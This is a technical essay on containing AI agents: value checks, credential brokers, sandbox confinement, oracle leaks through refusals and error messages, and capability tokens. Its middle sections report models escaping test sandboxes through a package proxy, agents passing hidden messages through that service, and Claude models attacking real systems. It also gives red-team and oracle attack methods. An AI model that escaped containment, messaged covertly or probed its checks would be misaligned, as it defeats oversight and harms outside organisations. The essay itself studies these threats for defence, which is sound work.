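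ScopeGate refuses the request if any answer is no or if an error occurs during the check. The company that runs the agent must write the policy from sources that no model can influence, and the policy can't change during a conversation. Planted text can therefore change the account the model requests, but not the list of approved accounts. Like Hartman's rule on justifications, ScopeGate doesn't let the agent supply the evidence for its own authorisation.

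For a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic prepared a request to replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's normal process carried it out on a simulated payment system. With ScopeGate in place, the same request failed because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

ScopeGate was then run through 48 fixed tests, including misspelled tool names, invisible characters, values of the wrong type and strange amounts, and allowed none of the unauthorised requests. The tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. That version accepted the special value "not a number", because checking whether it is greater than any number always returns false. The repaired version requires the amount to be a finite number within the permitted range.

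In a further test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as an attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Nine of the other rounds produced malformed requests, and two produced legitimate requests that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests.

These are small samples. If similar attacks succeeded 10% of the time, 29 in a row would still fail in about one run in 21. A check that wrongly refused a fifth of legitimate requests would still accept ten in a row in about one run in nine. Reading the published decision procedure can add to this evidence, because at about 20 lines it is short enough for the line-by-line inspection that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted.

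The tests and a close reading can't show that the policy itself is adequate. ScopeGate checks each request separately, so a $100 ceiling would still allow several refunds that together exceed the shop's limit for one order. Approved lists work better for some tools than for others. A merchant's payout account rarely changes, but each refund concerns a different order. The shop could load a customer's orders from its database before the conversation begins, but it can't list every acceptable email in advance.

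Neither a credential broker nor a check on values is sufficient alone. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate inside the application that runs the agent. If the agent's code could also read the provider's key, it could bypass ScopeGate and call the provider directly. A broker prevents this by withholding the key, and the check on values limits what the broker will do with it. In Hartman's Model A, the proxy could both withhold the key and check the values. In Model B, the agent calls the provider directly, so the provider or another component along the way would have to check them.

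### Many secrets in one place

Brokers collect secrets that would otherwise be spread across many machines, so a single break-in could expose all of them. Hartman rates this threat critical, the highest level in the draft. Posta also acknowledges the threat, noting that the gateway's database would hold every user's tokens for GitHub, Slack and other services.

Both writers point to the compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which companies send requests to many AI providers, so it often holds a key for each. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. The packages were available for about 40 minutes. They contained code to search a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and send them to the attackers.

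The scale of the damage is uncertain. Hartman's draft gives an estimate of about 500,000 affected corporate identities. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports a later estimate by the security company CloudSEK of more than 2,500 organizations and 430,000 automated software pipelines. CloudSEK says its figures are a reconstruction of exposure and that others need to verify them.

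The March attack is weaker evidence against brokers than it first appears. It did not affect customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, or users of its cloud service. The malicious code reached people who installed the PyPI package themselves or used other software that depended on it. It then searched their machines for any secrets it could read, whether or not those machines held a gateway's collection of keys. Keeping secrets away from ordinary programs, as a broker does, would have reduced the losses.

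The origin of the attack supports this reading. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace it to Trivy, a security scanner that had been compromised. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the same environment as its release process, where the scanner could read long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. The company's fixes include running the scanner separately and replacing those credentials with short-lived ones.

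A flaw in the gateway itself, disclosed in April, is better evidence for the objection. Anyone who could reach an affected gateway over the network could put database commands where a request normally carries the caller's key, and the gateway ran them before checking who the caller was. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attacks began 36 hours after a public database listed the flaw, and that they targeted tables containing providers' credentials. Sysdig, the security company that observed the attacks, did not confirm that any system had been compromised. The gateway's rules did not permit these requests, so this was a software flaw rather than an oracle, but it shows that attackers quickly go after a store of keys.

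LiteLLM was compromised again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a master key that the company had put in a public repository in May. The key opened an internal tool that the company used to run AI agents, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). LiteLLM noticed the mistake and removed the file but did not revoke the key. An attacker later used it to obtain a token that controlled all the company's GitHub repositories, then distributed another malicious version, which people downloaded about 49,000 times. The company had a place to keep its agents' credentials, but the unrevoked key still let the attacker get the token out.

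A broker can reduce the number of keys a company loses on average while raising the chance of losing them all at once. Suppose ten agents each hold one key, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing it in a year. On average the company loses half a key a year, and the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion. If a broker holds all ten keys and has a 1% yearly chance of a break-in that exposes them, the average loss falls to a tenth of a key, but the chance of losing everything rises to one in a hundred. Spreading keys out gives less protection than this example suggests, because separate machines are not independent. In the March attack, the same malicious package could run on many of them at once.

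Hartman tries to reduce the damage from a break-in by separating the policy component from the delivery component. Someone who controls only the policy component can't read the vault. But the delivery component acts on signed approvals, so an attacker who controls both the policy component and an agent could approve that agent's requests and collect a series of short-lived tokens. The delivery component also has to handle a real credential briefly whenever it issues a token. The draft requires it to erase the credential immediately afterwards and acknowledges that Model B can't remove the remaining risk.

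Posta proposes encrypting the stored tokens and keeping the master key in a separate service. Another component would have to authorise each decryption, so someone who broke into the token database could not use the database's access alone to read the tokens. This makes it harder to copy all the tokens at once. But the gateway still needs tokens, so the authorising component must grant some of its requests, and a compromised gateway could send those requests too.

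## Sandboxes with a permitted way out

A sandbox can contain no keys and still let the code inside it reach the outside world. An agent's code often needs something from outside the sandbox, such as a software package, so the sandbox's owner permits a connection to a service that supplies it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) analysed how such connections affect a program that its user wants to confine.

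### The confinement problem

Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, as a company might with a payroll program it has bought. The operating system can stop the program from opening files that the company hasn't shared, but the program might still send the salaries it processes to its author. If the program miscalculates someone's pay, the company can use the error as evidence for a complaint, but it will generally see no sign of a leak. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

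A program that keeps no memory between runs and never calls another program can't leak anything. Lampson considered this rule, total isolation, quite impractical because it forbids even routine requests to the operating system. He proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which a confined program may call an untrusted program only if that program is confined too. Trusting a program here means believing that it won't leak the data or help its callers leak it. A program that may call an unconfined and untrustworthy service can therefore leak data through that service.

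Suppose the online shop cuts its sandbox off from the internet but lets the agent's code request packages from an internet-connected service. The code has no permission to contact outside sites. But if it can get the package service to contact them, it has the authority to do so in Miller and Shapiro's sense, whatever the sandbox's network settings are.

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels carry information the program has to send as part of its work. His example is the bill for the program's services, which its owner must receive and which could encode some of the customer's data. Covert channels are features that nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's load on the computer, which another program can detect from the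 system's performance. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert channels too.

An operating system can close storage channels fairly easily, but finding them all is difficult. For the other two kinds, Lampson proposed that the customer decide what goes into them. The customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the program's owner could reject the job but not change the amount. Limiting how much information a channel can carry is easier. For instance, a bill restricted to 1,024 possible amounts can reveal at most ten yes-or-no facts about the data. Hiding a program's effect on the computer's load can make the system much less efficient, because the operating system may have to slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

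A request for a package is a legitimate channel, because the code has to name the package it wants. The shop could apply Lampson's remedy by choosing the packages itself and copying them into the sandbox before the agent starts. The code would then need no connection to the package service, but an agent that later needed another package would have to wait for an employee to add it.

### The package proxy at OpenAI

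In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion a week earlier and blamed an autonomous AI agent, but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security weaknesses, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability.

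The test environment had no direct internet access. The only network service it permitted was a proxy that OpenAI ran on its own network for installing software packages. The proxy fetched packages from public registries and kept copies, so the agents' machines didn't have to contact the registries. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that it intended this design to reduce direct outside access and make the service more reliable. But the proxy needed its own internet connection to fetch packages, and the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the proxy.

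The proxy's rules didn't permit internet access for the agents, so the flaw did not make it an oracle. But the choice of permitted service determined what the agents could attack. The proxy was one of the few things outside the sandbox that they could send requests to, and it had the internet connection they lacked. OpenAI could have used Lampson's transitivity rule to identify the proxy as a weak point before anyone knew of a flaw, because it was relying on an unconfined program to reject any forbidden request from the agents.

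Correcting the proxy's code was not enough to keep agents off the internet. Their activity had already put the service out of action on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI blocked the weak points it knew about and restricted the requests agents could make. It resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents regained internet access the next day. A package manager has many functions, so it fits poorly with the old requirement that a guard be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

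OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report add that agents meant to stay isolated from one another exchanged messages through the package service. In Lampson's terms, the service was a storage channel. This case is closer to an oracle because the agents at first used only the access OpenAI had given them. Whether it fully meets the definition of an oracle depends on whether OpenAI's rules allowed agents to store their own files there or only to install packages. If the rules allowed agents to store files, fixing software flaws would not have stopped the messages.

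These agents were persistent, and many had tasks they could not complete. No attacker misled them at the start. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, which the company grouped into three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

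A partner company, Irregular, built the environments for these tests. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. Anthropic contrasted this "open path" with the novel vulnerability in OpenAI's case. No guard stood between the models and the internet, so they didn't need to break through one or combine its permitted answers. Anthropic had decided to withhold access, but nothing enforced the decision. The false statement about access also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

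Anthropic corrected its count in September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. The set included a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The rate at which models misuse an open connection cannot be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic did not report how many runs had one.

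The model in the fourth incident had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test prevented it, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The environment also had an unintended route to the internet.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in its transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude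 Opus 4.7, by contrast, proceeded with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. An owner therefore can't count on an agent to notice that a boundary is missing and act as if it were there.

Testers sometimes give an agent internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute did so for Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows such access by default. Sealing the network would have prevented these actions, but a test that requires the internet needs a guard that checks what the agent does online.

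### Tests with a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has since measured how often its models take advantage of an opening. It deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the November release that these figures accompanied:

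| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The first two models would differ by only two cases in a thousand scenarios, which is too few to rank them. The improvement over Mythos 5 is large. The test measures what models do when a sandbox is weak, but a company also needs to know how often its sandboxes are weak. Suppose one run in a hundred has an opening like those in the test. In 100,000 runs, a model with Mythos 5's rate would use an opening about 390 times, and one with Mythos 5.2's rate about 31 times. Halving the number of faulty sandboxes would halve both figures.

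Some openings are accidental. Anthropic reported in September that an external tester had seen Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity.

The rates depend heavily on the scenario. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time, far above the 3% for the newest models in the weakened sandbox. Recognising the test may also affect the results. In separate behavioural audits, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offered little estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The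 true rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 3.1%.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI first blocked access to the package proxy, then removed the proxy from the research environment. Its longer-term plan bars high-risk work from "direct or transitive" internet access, which is close to Lampson's rule of 1973. OpenAI is also moving untrusted code into stronger sandboxes based on virtual machines and adding two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider computing cluster. It will isolate, restrict or replace the services that agents can still reach.

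The plan's one permitted way out is a cached internet service, which high-risk work may use when a specific task needs it. A live fetch sends a request to another site, but a cache that returns only stored pages doesn't have to. OpenAI says it will allow live fetching for other research case by case. The two layers of isolation should help if one fails, but they don't protect against requests that both allow.

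Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moved its own high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. Partners must now run such tests without internet access by default. The only outside connection allowed is to the model, with the access keys kept outside the environment. Partners must verify this setup before every evaluation, which would probably have caught the open connection behind the July incidents. Anthropic also wants partners to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

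Other changes aim to make agents less likely to look for a way out. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution and to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", since a false description can mislead the model. OpenAI is training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible. It also found that its usual product instructions and software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. This suggests that its ordinary products are less risky than the test results imply, but OpenAI will still need to contain research models whenever it removes those safeguards to measure what the models can do.

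Both companies also expanded their monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. But a separate monitor that reviews models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

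## Monitors whose answers carry information

A monitor that blocks a request has to send the agent some reply, and that reply can depend on facts the agent isn't allowed to see. Suppose the online shop's monitor refuses refunds to customers the fraud team has flagged, and the agent isn't allowed to see the flags. If the agent requests a small refund that breaks no other rule and the monitor refuses it, the agent learns that the customer is flagged.

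One yes-or-no answer can split the possibilities into at most two groups, so *k* answers can split them into at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>. Ten answers were enough to find a store credit balance among 1,024 possible values. How close a caller gets to this limit depends on how freely it can choose its questions.

### A PIN in fifteen questions

When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the bank's security module checks it and answers yes or no. A dishonest programmer at the bank who tries the 10,000 possible PINs one by one needs about 5,000 attempts on average, because each "no" rules out only one PIN. Bond and Zieliński (2003) showed in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* that about 15 questions to the module were enough.

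The weakness was in the table that converts the characters of an encrypted account number into the digits of a PIN. Many modules did not treat this table as sensitive and let the calling program supply it with every request. Bond and Zieliński give the example of a table that turns 7 into 1 and every other character into 0. If the programmer sends this table with a trial PIN of 0000, the module answers yes only when the customer's original PIN contains no 7, so a yes rules out 3,439 PINs.

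Their program chose each table and trial PIN so that, given the earlier answers, yes and no were about equally likely. In a sample run for the PIN 3491, the first answer left 4,096 possible PINs, the fifth left 302, the tenth left 6, and the thirteenth identified the PIN. Over all possible PINs, the program needed 15 questions on average and 24 at worst. Any method using yes-or-no questions needs at least about 13.4 on average, so the module's answers revealed nearly as much as such answers can.

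Bond and Zieliński used the method to extract PINs from an IBM 4758. They also devised a version for a programmer who can't choose the trial PIN. It reuses the customer's correct PIN, which arrives encrypted from a cash machine, and makes only small changes to the table. It needed 16.5 questions on average.

A typical module could check about 60 PINs a second on top of its normal work. In a 30-minute lunch break, plain guessing would find about 24 PINs, while the new method would find about 7,000. With a withdrawal limit of £300 per card, the money at risk rose from £7,200 to £2.1 million, although one thief could withdraw only £30,000 to £50,000 of it a day. Banks had accepted the risk of guessing because they assumed that each answer tested only one possible PIN, which made guessing slow, and they expected customers to report strange withdrawals before the losses grew large.

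An alarm for wrong guesses would not have been a reliable defence. Bond and Zieliński considered a bank that raises an alarm after three failures in a row on one account. The customer's correct PIN entries would reset the count, so a programmer could spread the extra checks between them without setting off the alarm. They also doubted that an auditor would notice 15 extra checks among millions, or that a bank could keep its alarm rules secret from its own programmers.

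### Limiting what the caller can ask

Some of the bank's PIN methods work only with the standard table, so for those the module can refuse any other. Banks with their own tables were harder to protect. The module could require a table to produce as many different digits as possible, which would exclude a table made mostly of zeros, but the version of the attack that makes small changes to the table would still work. For full protection, Bond and Zieliński proposed that the module accept only cryptographically authorised tables. In the longer term they preferred random PINs, stored encrypted, which need no table. The Register's *How to get an ATM PIN in 15 guesses* (2003) reports that Bond's advice for the meantime was to make sure nobody could change the table without permission.

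IBM's later modules offer a control of this kind. According to IBM's *Decimalization tables*, a bank can load and activate approved tables, and the module then rejects any request that uses a different table. But IBM (2014) lists the control as disabled by default, so a bank has to switch it on. The bank also has to load the same tables into all its modules, because IBM's software sends each request to whichever module has capacity.

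With the control on, the module still answers yes or no, and a programmer can still guess PINs one at a time, but the caller no longer decides what the answer means. Developers of tools for agents face the same choice. Suppose the shop lets its agent check a customer's five-digit ZIP code without seeing it. If the tool accepts only a complete code, an agent that knows nothing else about the customer needs about 50,000 guesses on average. If the developer also lets the agent ask about a range of codes, it never needs more than 17 questions.

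### Error messages as decryption oracles

An error message can also serve as a yes-or-no answer. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher described an attack on web servers that received secret keys encrypted with RSA. After decrypting a message, the server checked that it began with the expected bytes, and some servers returned a distinctive error if it did not. RSA lets anyone multiply an encrypted number by a chosen factor without decrypting it, so an eavesdropper who had recorded someone else's message could send the server altered copies. The presence or absence of the error narrowed the range in which the original number could lie. After roughly a million messages, the eavesdropper could recover the number, although the server had never sent out any decrypted text.

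In 2002, Serge Vaudenay found a related problem in encryption that works on fixed-size blocks. The sender fills the last block with padding in a set pattern, and the receiver checks the pattern after decrypting. If the receiver reports bad padding differently from other errors, an attacker who can send it altered messages can work out the text byte by byte. Cryptographers call a receiver of either kind a decryption oracle, because an attacker can use its error messages to decrypt what it was supposed to keep secret.

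The banks' modules contained a similar check. A PIN travels between banks in an encrypted block that combines it with the account number by XOR. Anderson and colleagues explain that the module decrypts the block, removes the account number that the caller supplies and tests whether each remaining PIN digit is below ten. The test catches accidental errors well, but it also leaks information about the PIN. Suppose a PIN digit is 8 and the matching account digit is 0. If the caller claims the account digit is 2, the module computes 8 ⊕ 2 = 10 and reports a failure. If the PIN digit were 5, it would compute 5 ⊕ 2 = 7 and report no error. By trying different account numbers and noting which fail, a caller can narrow a digit down to two neighbouring values. Clulow found further steps that identify the exact PIN.

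One fix is for the receiver to send the same error whichever check failed, so the reply no longer shows whether the format was correct. Web servers did this for RSA by continuing with a random key when the format was wrong, so that the connection failed later, as it would with any other bad message. Uniform errors are hard to get exactly right, because if the receiver takes slightly longer over one kind of failure, the timing can still reveal which check failed.

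Authenticated encryption removes the cause. The sender adds a tag computed with a secret key, and the receiver checks the tag before it looks at anything else. Nobody without the key can make a valid tag for an altered message, so the receiver rejects all altered messages, and the attacker learns nothing because the rejection was certain. In the banks' case, a tag covering both the PIN and the account number would make the module reject a false account number before testing any digits. This doesn't directly work in Bleichenbacher's case, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key and the two sides share no secret for a tag. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web's main encryption protocol, dropped that way of sending keys.

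### When a refusal gives the answer

Database researchers encountered a similar problem with refusals in auditors. These programs stand between a database and its users and refuse any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a private value.

Suppose a database holds three different numbers. A user may ask for the largest number in any group but must not learn which number is in which position. The user asks for the largest of all three, and the auditor answers 9. The user then asks for the largest of the first two. If that is also 9, the auditor can answer, because the user still won't know which of the two is 9. If it is smaller, say 6, the answer would show that the third number is 9, so the auditor refuses. Since the auditor refuses only in the second case, the user can infer from the refusal that the third number is 9, which the refusal was meant to hide.

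A single refusal can reveal even more. In an example from Shmatikov's lecture *Query Auditing*, the auditor discloses that three numbers add up to 15, then refuses to disclose the largest. Disclosing it would reveal the individual numbers only if all three were 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that they are.

A refusal can also reveal more when combined with a later answer. In another of Shmatikov's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor refuses, which it does only if both numbers are within 1 of the same end of the range. The auditor then gives the sum of the second and third numbers as 50, so the second can't be near 100. The user now knows that the first two numbers are between 0 and 1 and that the third is between 49 and 50. An auditor that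 tracked its answers but not its refusals would not detect that the second answer reveals all three numbers to within 1.

### Refusals the asker can predict

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that an auditor decide whether to refuse using only what the asker already knows. If *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>*t*</sub> are the questions so far and *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> are the earlier replies, the decision on the newest question has the form

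decision = *f*(*q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>*t*</sub>; *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

The formula does not use the private data, so an asker who knows the auditor's rule could calculate the decision in advance (or "simulate" the auditor). The asker therefore learns nothing from a refusal.

In the example with three numbers, the auditor considers every set whose largest member is 9. For some of these sets, the largest of the first two numbers would reveal the third. The auditor therefore refuses the second question whatever the true answer is, so the user can't tell from the refusal whether the actual set is one of them.

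This means the auditor also withholds some harmless answers. If the 9 is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, the true answer would have been safe two times out of three. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that an auditor can handle questions about maximums this way, and that it can handle sums under a definition of privacy that also counts partial disclosure. Later papers take other approaches. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics, and *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* aims to prevent a user from learning anything about the sensitive data, not just its exact values.

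Predictable refusals don't make the remaining answers safe, because an answer can reveal more to someone who knows more. We can restate three equations from Shmatikov in terms of fraud flags. Suppose the shop's agent learns that exactly one of the customers W, X and Y has a flag, exactly one of X and Z does, and exactly one of Y and Z does. These equations would have many solutions if the unknowns could be any numbers, but the agent knows that each customer either has a flag or doesn't. If Z had none, X and Y would both have one, which contradicts the first answer. So Z has a flag, X and Y don't, and W does. An auditor has to allow for such background knowledge, which is harder when the agent can also search the web or read notes from an earlier task.

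### What the monitor may read

This work suggests a useful test for designers of an agent's monitor, whether the agent could have predicted the refusal. If the decision depends only on the request, a known rule and material the agent has already seen, refusals can't leak private data. The shop's $100 limit passes this test, but the rule about fraud flags fails because an agent that could request $1 refunds for 1,000 customers could learn which of them are flagged.

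The shop could stop the monitor from reading anything the agent may not read, but then the monitor couldn't refuse refunds to flagged customers. The shop could instead hide the outcome from the agent by having the monitor always reply "request received" and letting the payment system tell the customer the result. The agent then couldn't settle a complaint in one conversation, which is much of the reason for having it. The shop could also tie each conversation to one customer, as it might already do to prevent a confused deputy. The agent could still learn that customer's flag but couldn't go through the whole list. This is probably good enough for a shop, but it wouldn't be for a hospital whose monitor consulted patients' diagnoses.

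A monitor that is itself a language model needs more care because it may read a great deal of private material and can explain its decisions in sentences, which might repeat something from another customer's file. The shop can limit this by making the monitor choose from a fixed list of replies. With 16 replies on the list, each one can convey at most as much as four yes-or-no answers. Lampson's restriction on the amount of a bill similarly limited what a program could hide in it. If the choice of reply depends on private facts, an agent can still learn more from one of 16 possible replies than from a plain refusal.

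### How much reason to give

Honest agents also need to know why a request failed. Suppose a refund request has five fields and the agent gets one wrong. If the reply identifies the field, the agent can correct it on the next attempt. If the reply is only "refused", the agent may have to try changing each field in turn, which looks much like probing. Unexplained refusals can therefore make it harder for staff to recognise an agent that is actually trying to get around the gateway. Explaining that an employee must approve refunds above $100 also gives the agent a permitted way to finish the task, so a persistent agent may have less reason to look for a way around the limit.

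Explaining a rule seems to carry little risk when the rule depends on nothing secret. In ScopeGate's small adaptive test, the attacking model received the reason for each refusal and still made no successful unauthorised request. The shop can say that an amount is too large or that an order number is missing a digit, since the agent could work out both from the request and the rules. It should be more careful with reasons such as "this customer is under investigation" or "another customer already uses this address".

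Features meant for debugging a security module can also help an attacker. Anderson and colleagues describe check values, which a module calculated by encrypting a fixed string under a key so that staff could detect typing mistakes and trace faults. The designers knew that an attacker could test guesses against a check value, but they thought trying all 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys would take too much computation. They had not allowed for an attacker who collects check values for many keys and searches for all of them at once, as in Clulow's attack on PKCS #11.

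The shop can keep its debugging information but change who receives it. The agent gets a short reply from the fixed list and a reference number, while the full reason goes into a log that only employees can read. The reference numbers should count upwards in a single series, since a different series for each reason would reveal the reason. This slows honest work, because an agent that gets stuck overnight may have to wait until a developer reads the log in the morning. During development, the shop can run a copy of the gateway with invented customers and show the agent every detail. That will catch most mistakes in how requests are formed, but not faults that appear only with real orders.

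### When refusals should end the task

The shop could also stop the task after a certain number of refusals and pass it to an employee. Counting only refusals in a row interrupts honest work least, but the PIN case shows its weakness, because ordinary successful requests reset the count. Counting all refusals in a task fixes this but interrupts honest work far more often. Suppose an honest agent makes 40 requests in a task and the monitor wrongly or harmlessly refuses each with a 5% chance, independently of the others. A limit of three refusals in a row would stop fewer than one task in 200, while a limit of three in total would stop almost a third.

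The agent can also learn as much from an approval as from a refusal, so a shop that wants to limit what the agent learns about a customer has to limit the total number of questions. If the bank's module had answered only three questions about each account, even the best-chosen ones would have left at least 1,250 possible PINs on average. A bank can't impose such a limit, because customers use their PINs for years and the module has to check them each time. The shop could impose one more easily, since few complaints require dozens of checks on the same customer.

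It also matters whether the count belongs to the conversation or to the customer's record. If it belongs to the conversation, it returns to zero whenever the agent starts a new one. A count on the customer's record carries over and covers every agent the shop uses, but one faulty agent can then use up the allowance and block the others from helping that customer. An employee therefore needs a way to reset the count after reading the log.

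## Capability-based designs and what they leave open

Hardy concluded from the compiler's failure that a program should receive a capability instead of a file name. The idea was more than twenty years old by then. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the term "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for computers that run several people's programs at once.

### Names that carry permission

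In the 1966 design, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. A program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it can't name an object that isn't on the list. It can't invent an entry either, because only the operating system can change the list.

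In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro trace confused deputies to access lists, which separate a file's name from the right to use it. They call the alternative "no designation without authority".

With capabilities, Tymshare's customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler would have used that capability to write the debugging output and its own capability to write the statistics. A customer with no capability for BILL could not have given one to the compiler, so the billing records would have been safe. The programmers would still have had to make the compiler use each capability for its intended purpose, because a compiler that tried every capability it held until one worked could still be confused.

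The online shop could start each support conversation with a capability for one customer's order. The model could still write any order number in a message, but the number alone would not let it look up or refund anything.

### Attenuation with a refund token

The holder of a capability can often pass on a weaker version of it, which is called attenuation. For example, an agent that can issue refunds on an order might give a helper agent the right to refund only part of the price. The operating system can prevent the helper from regaining the full right within one computer, but between separate services the token itself has to prevent this.

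Macaroons, which date from 2014, are tokens designed for this purpose. As Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) explain in *Delegation Without Trust*, any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon but nobody can remove them. This works because each restriction changes a tag at the end of the token. Let *F* be a function that computes a tag from a secret and a piece of text, and that nobody can run backwards. The shop's gateway has a secret key *k* and makes a refund token as follows:

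1. It computes *t*<sub>0</sub> = *F*(*k*, "refund").
2. It adds a restriction to one order with *t*<sub>1</sub> = *F*(*t*<sub>0</sub>, "order 5512").
3. It adds a price limit with *t*<sub>2</sub> = *F*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, "at most $100").
4. It gives the agent the three pieces of text and the last tag, *t*<sub>2</sub>.

The agent can then add "at most $60" by computing *t*<sub>3</sub> = *F*(*t*<sub>2</sub>, "at most $60") and give the helper the longer text with *t*<sub>3</sub>. If the helper deletes the new restriction, it needs *t*<sub>2</sub>, the tag for the shorter text, and it can't calculate *t*<sub>2</sub> from *t*<sub>3</sub>. When the helper requests a refund, the gateway recomputes the chain from *k*, compares the last tag with the one the helper sent, and applies every restriction in the text.

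The agent didn't have to contact the gateway to make the weaker token, which is convenient when many agents divide up a job. But the token doesn't record past uses. If "at most $100" applies to each request, the helper can use the token repeatedly. If it means $100 in total, the gateway has to count the refunds already made on the order, as it would without macaroons.

### Can anyone revoke or confine a capability?

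*Capability Myths Demolished* replies to two influential objections to capabilities. The first is that nobody can take a capability back once a program has it. The second is that a capability can't be confined, because its holder can pass it to anyone.

*Capability Myths Demolished* credits Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, with a solution to the conflict between sharing access freely and revoking it later. Suppose a program called Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. Alice creates a small program that forwards Bob's messages to Carol, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder only. When Alice tells the forwarder to stop, Bob still has the capability, but it no longer does anything. If Bob has shared it with others, they lose access to Carol too.

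The objection is therefore literally true, since Alice never takes back Bob's capability, but she can still end the access it gave. Miller and Shapiro point out that the supposed proofs against capabilities covered only how permissions were arranged. Here the forwarder's behaviour changes while Bob's permission to contact it stays the same.

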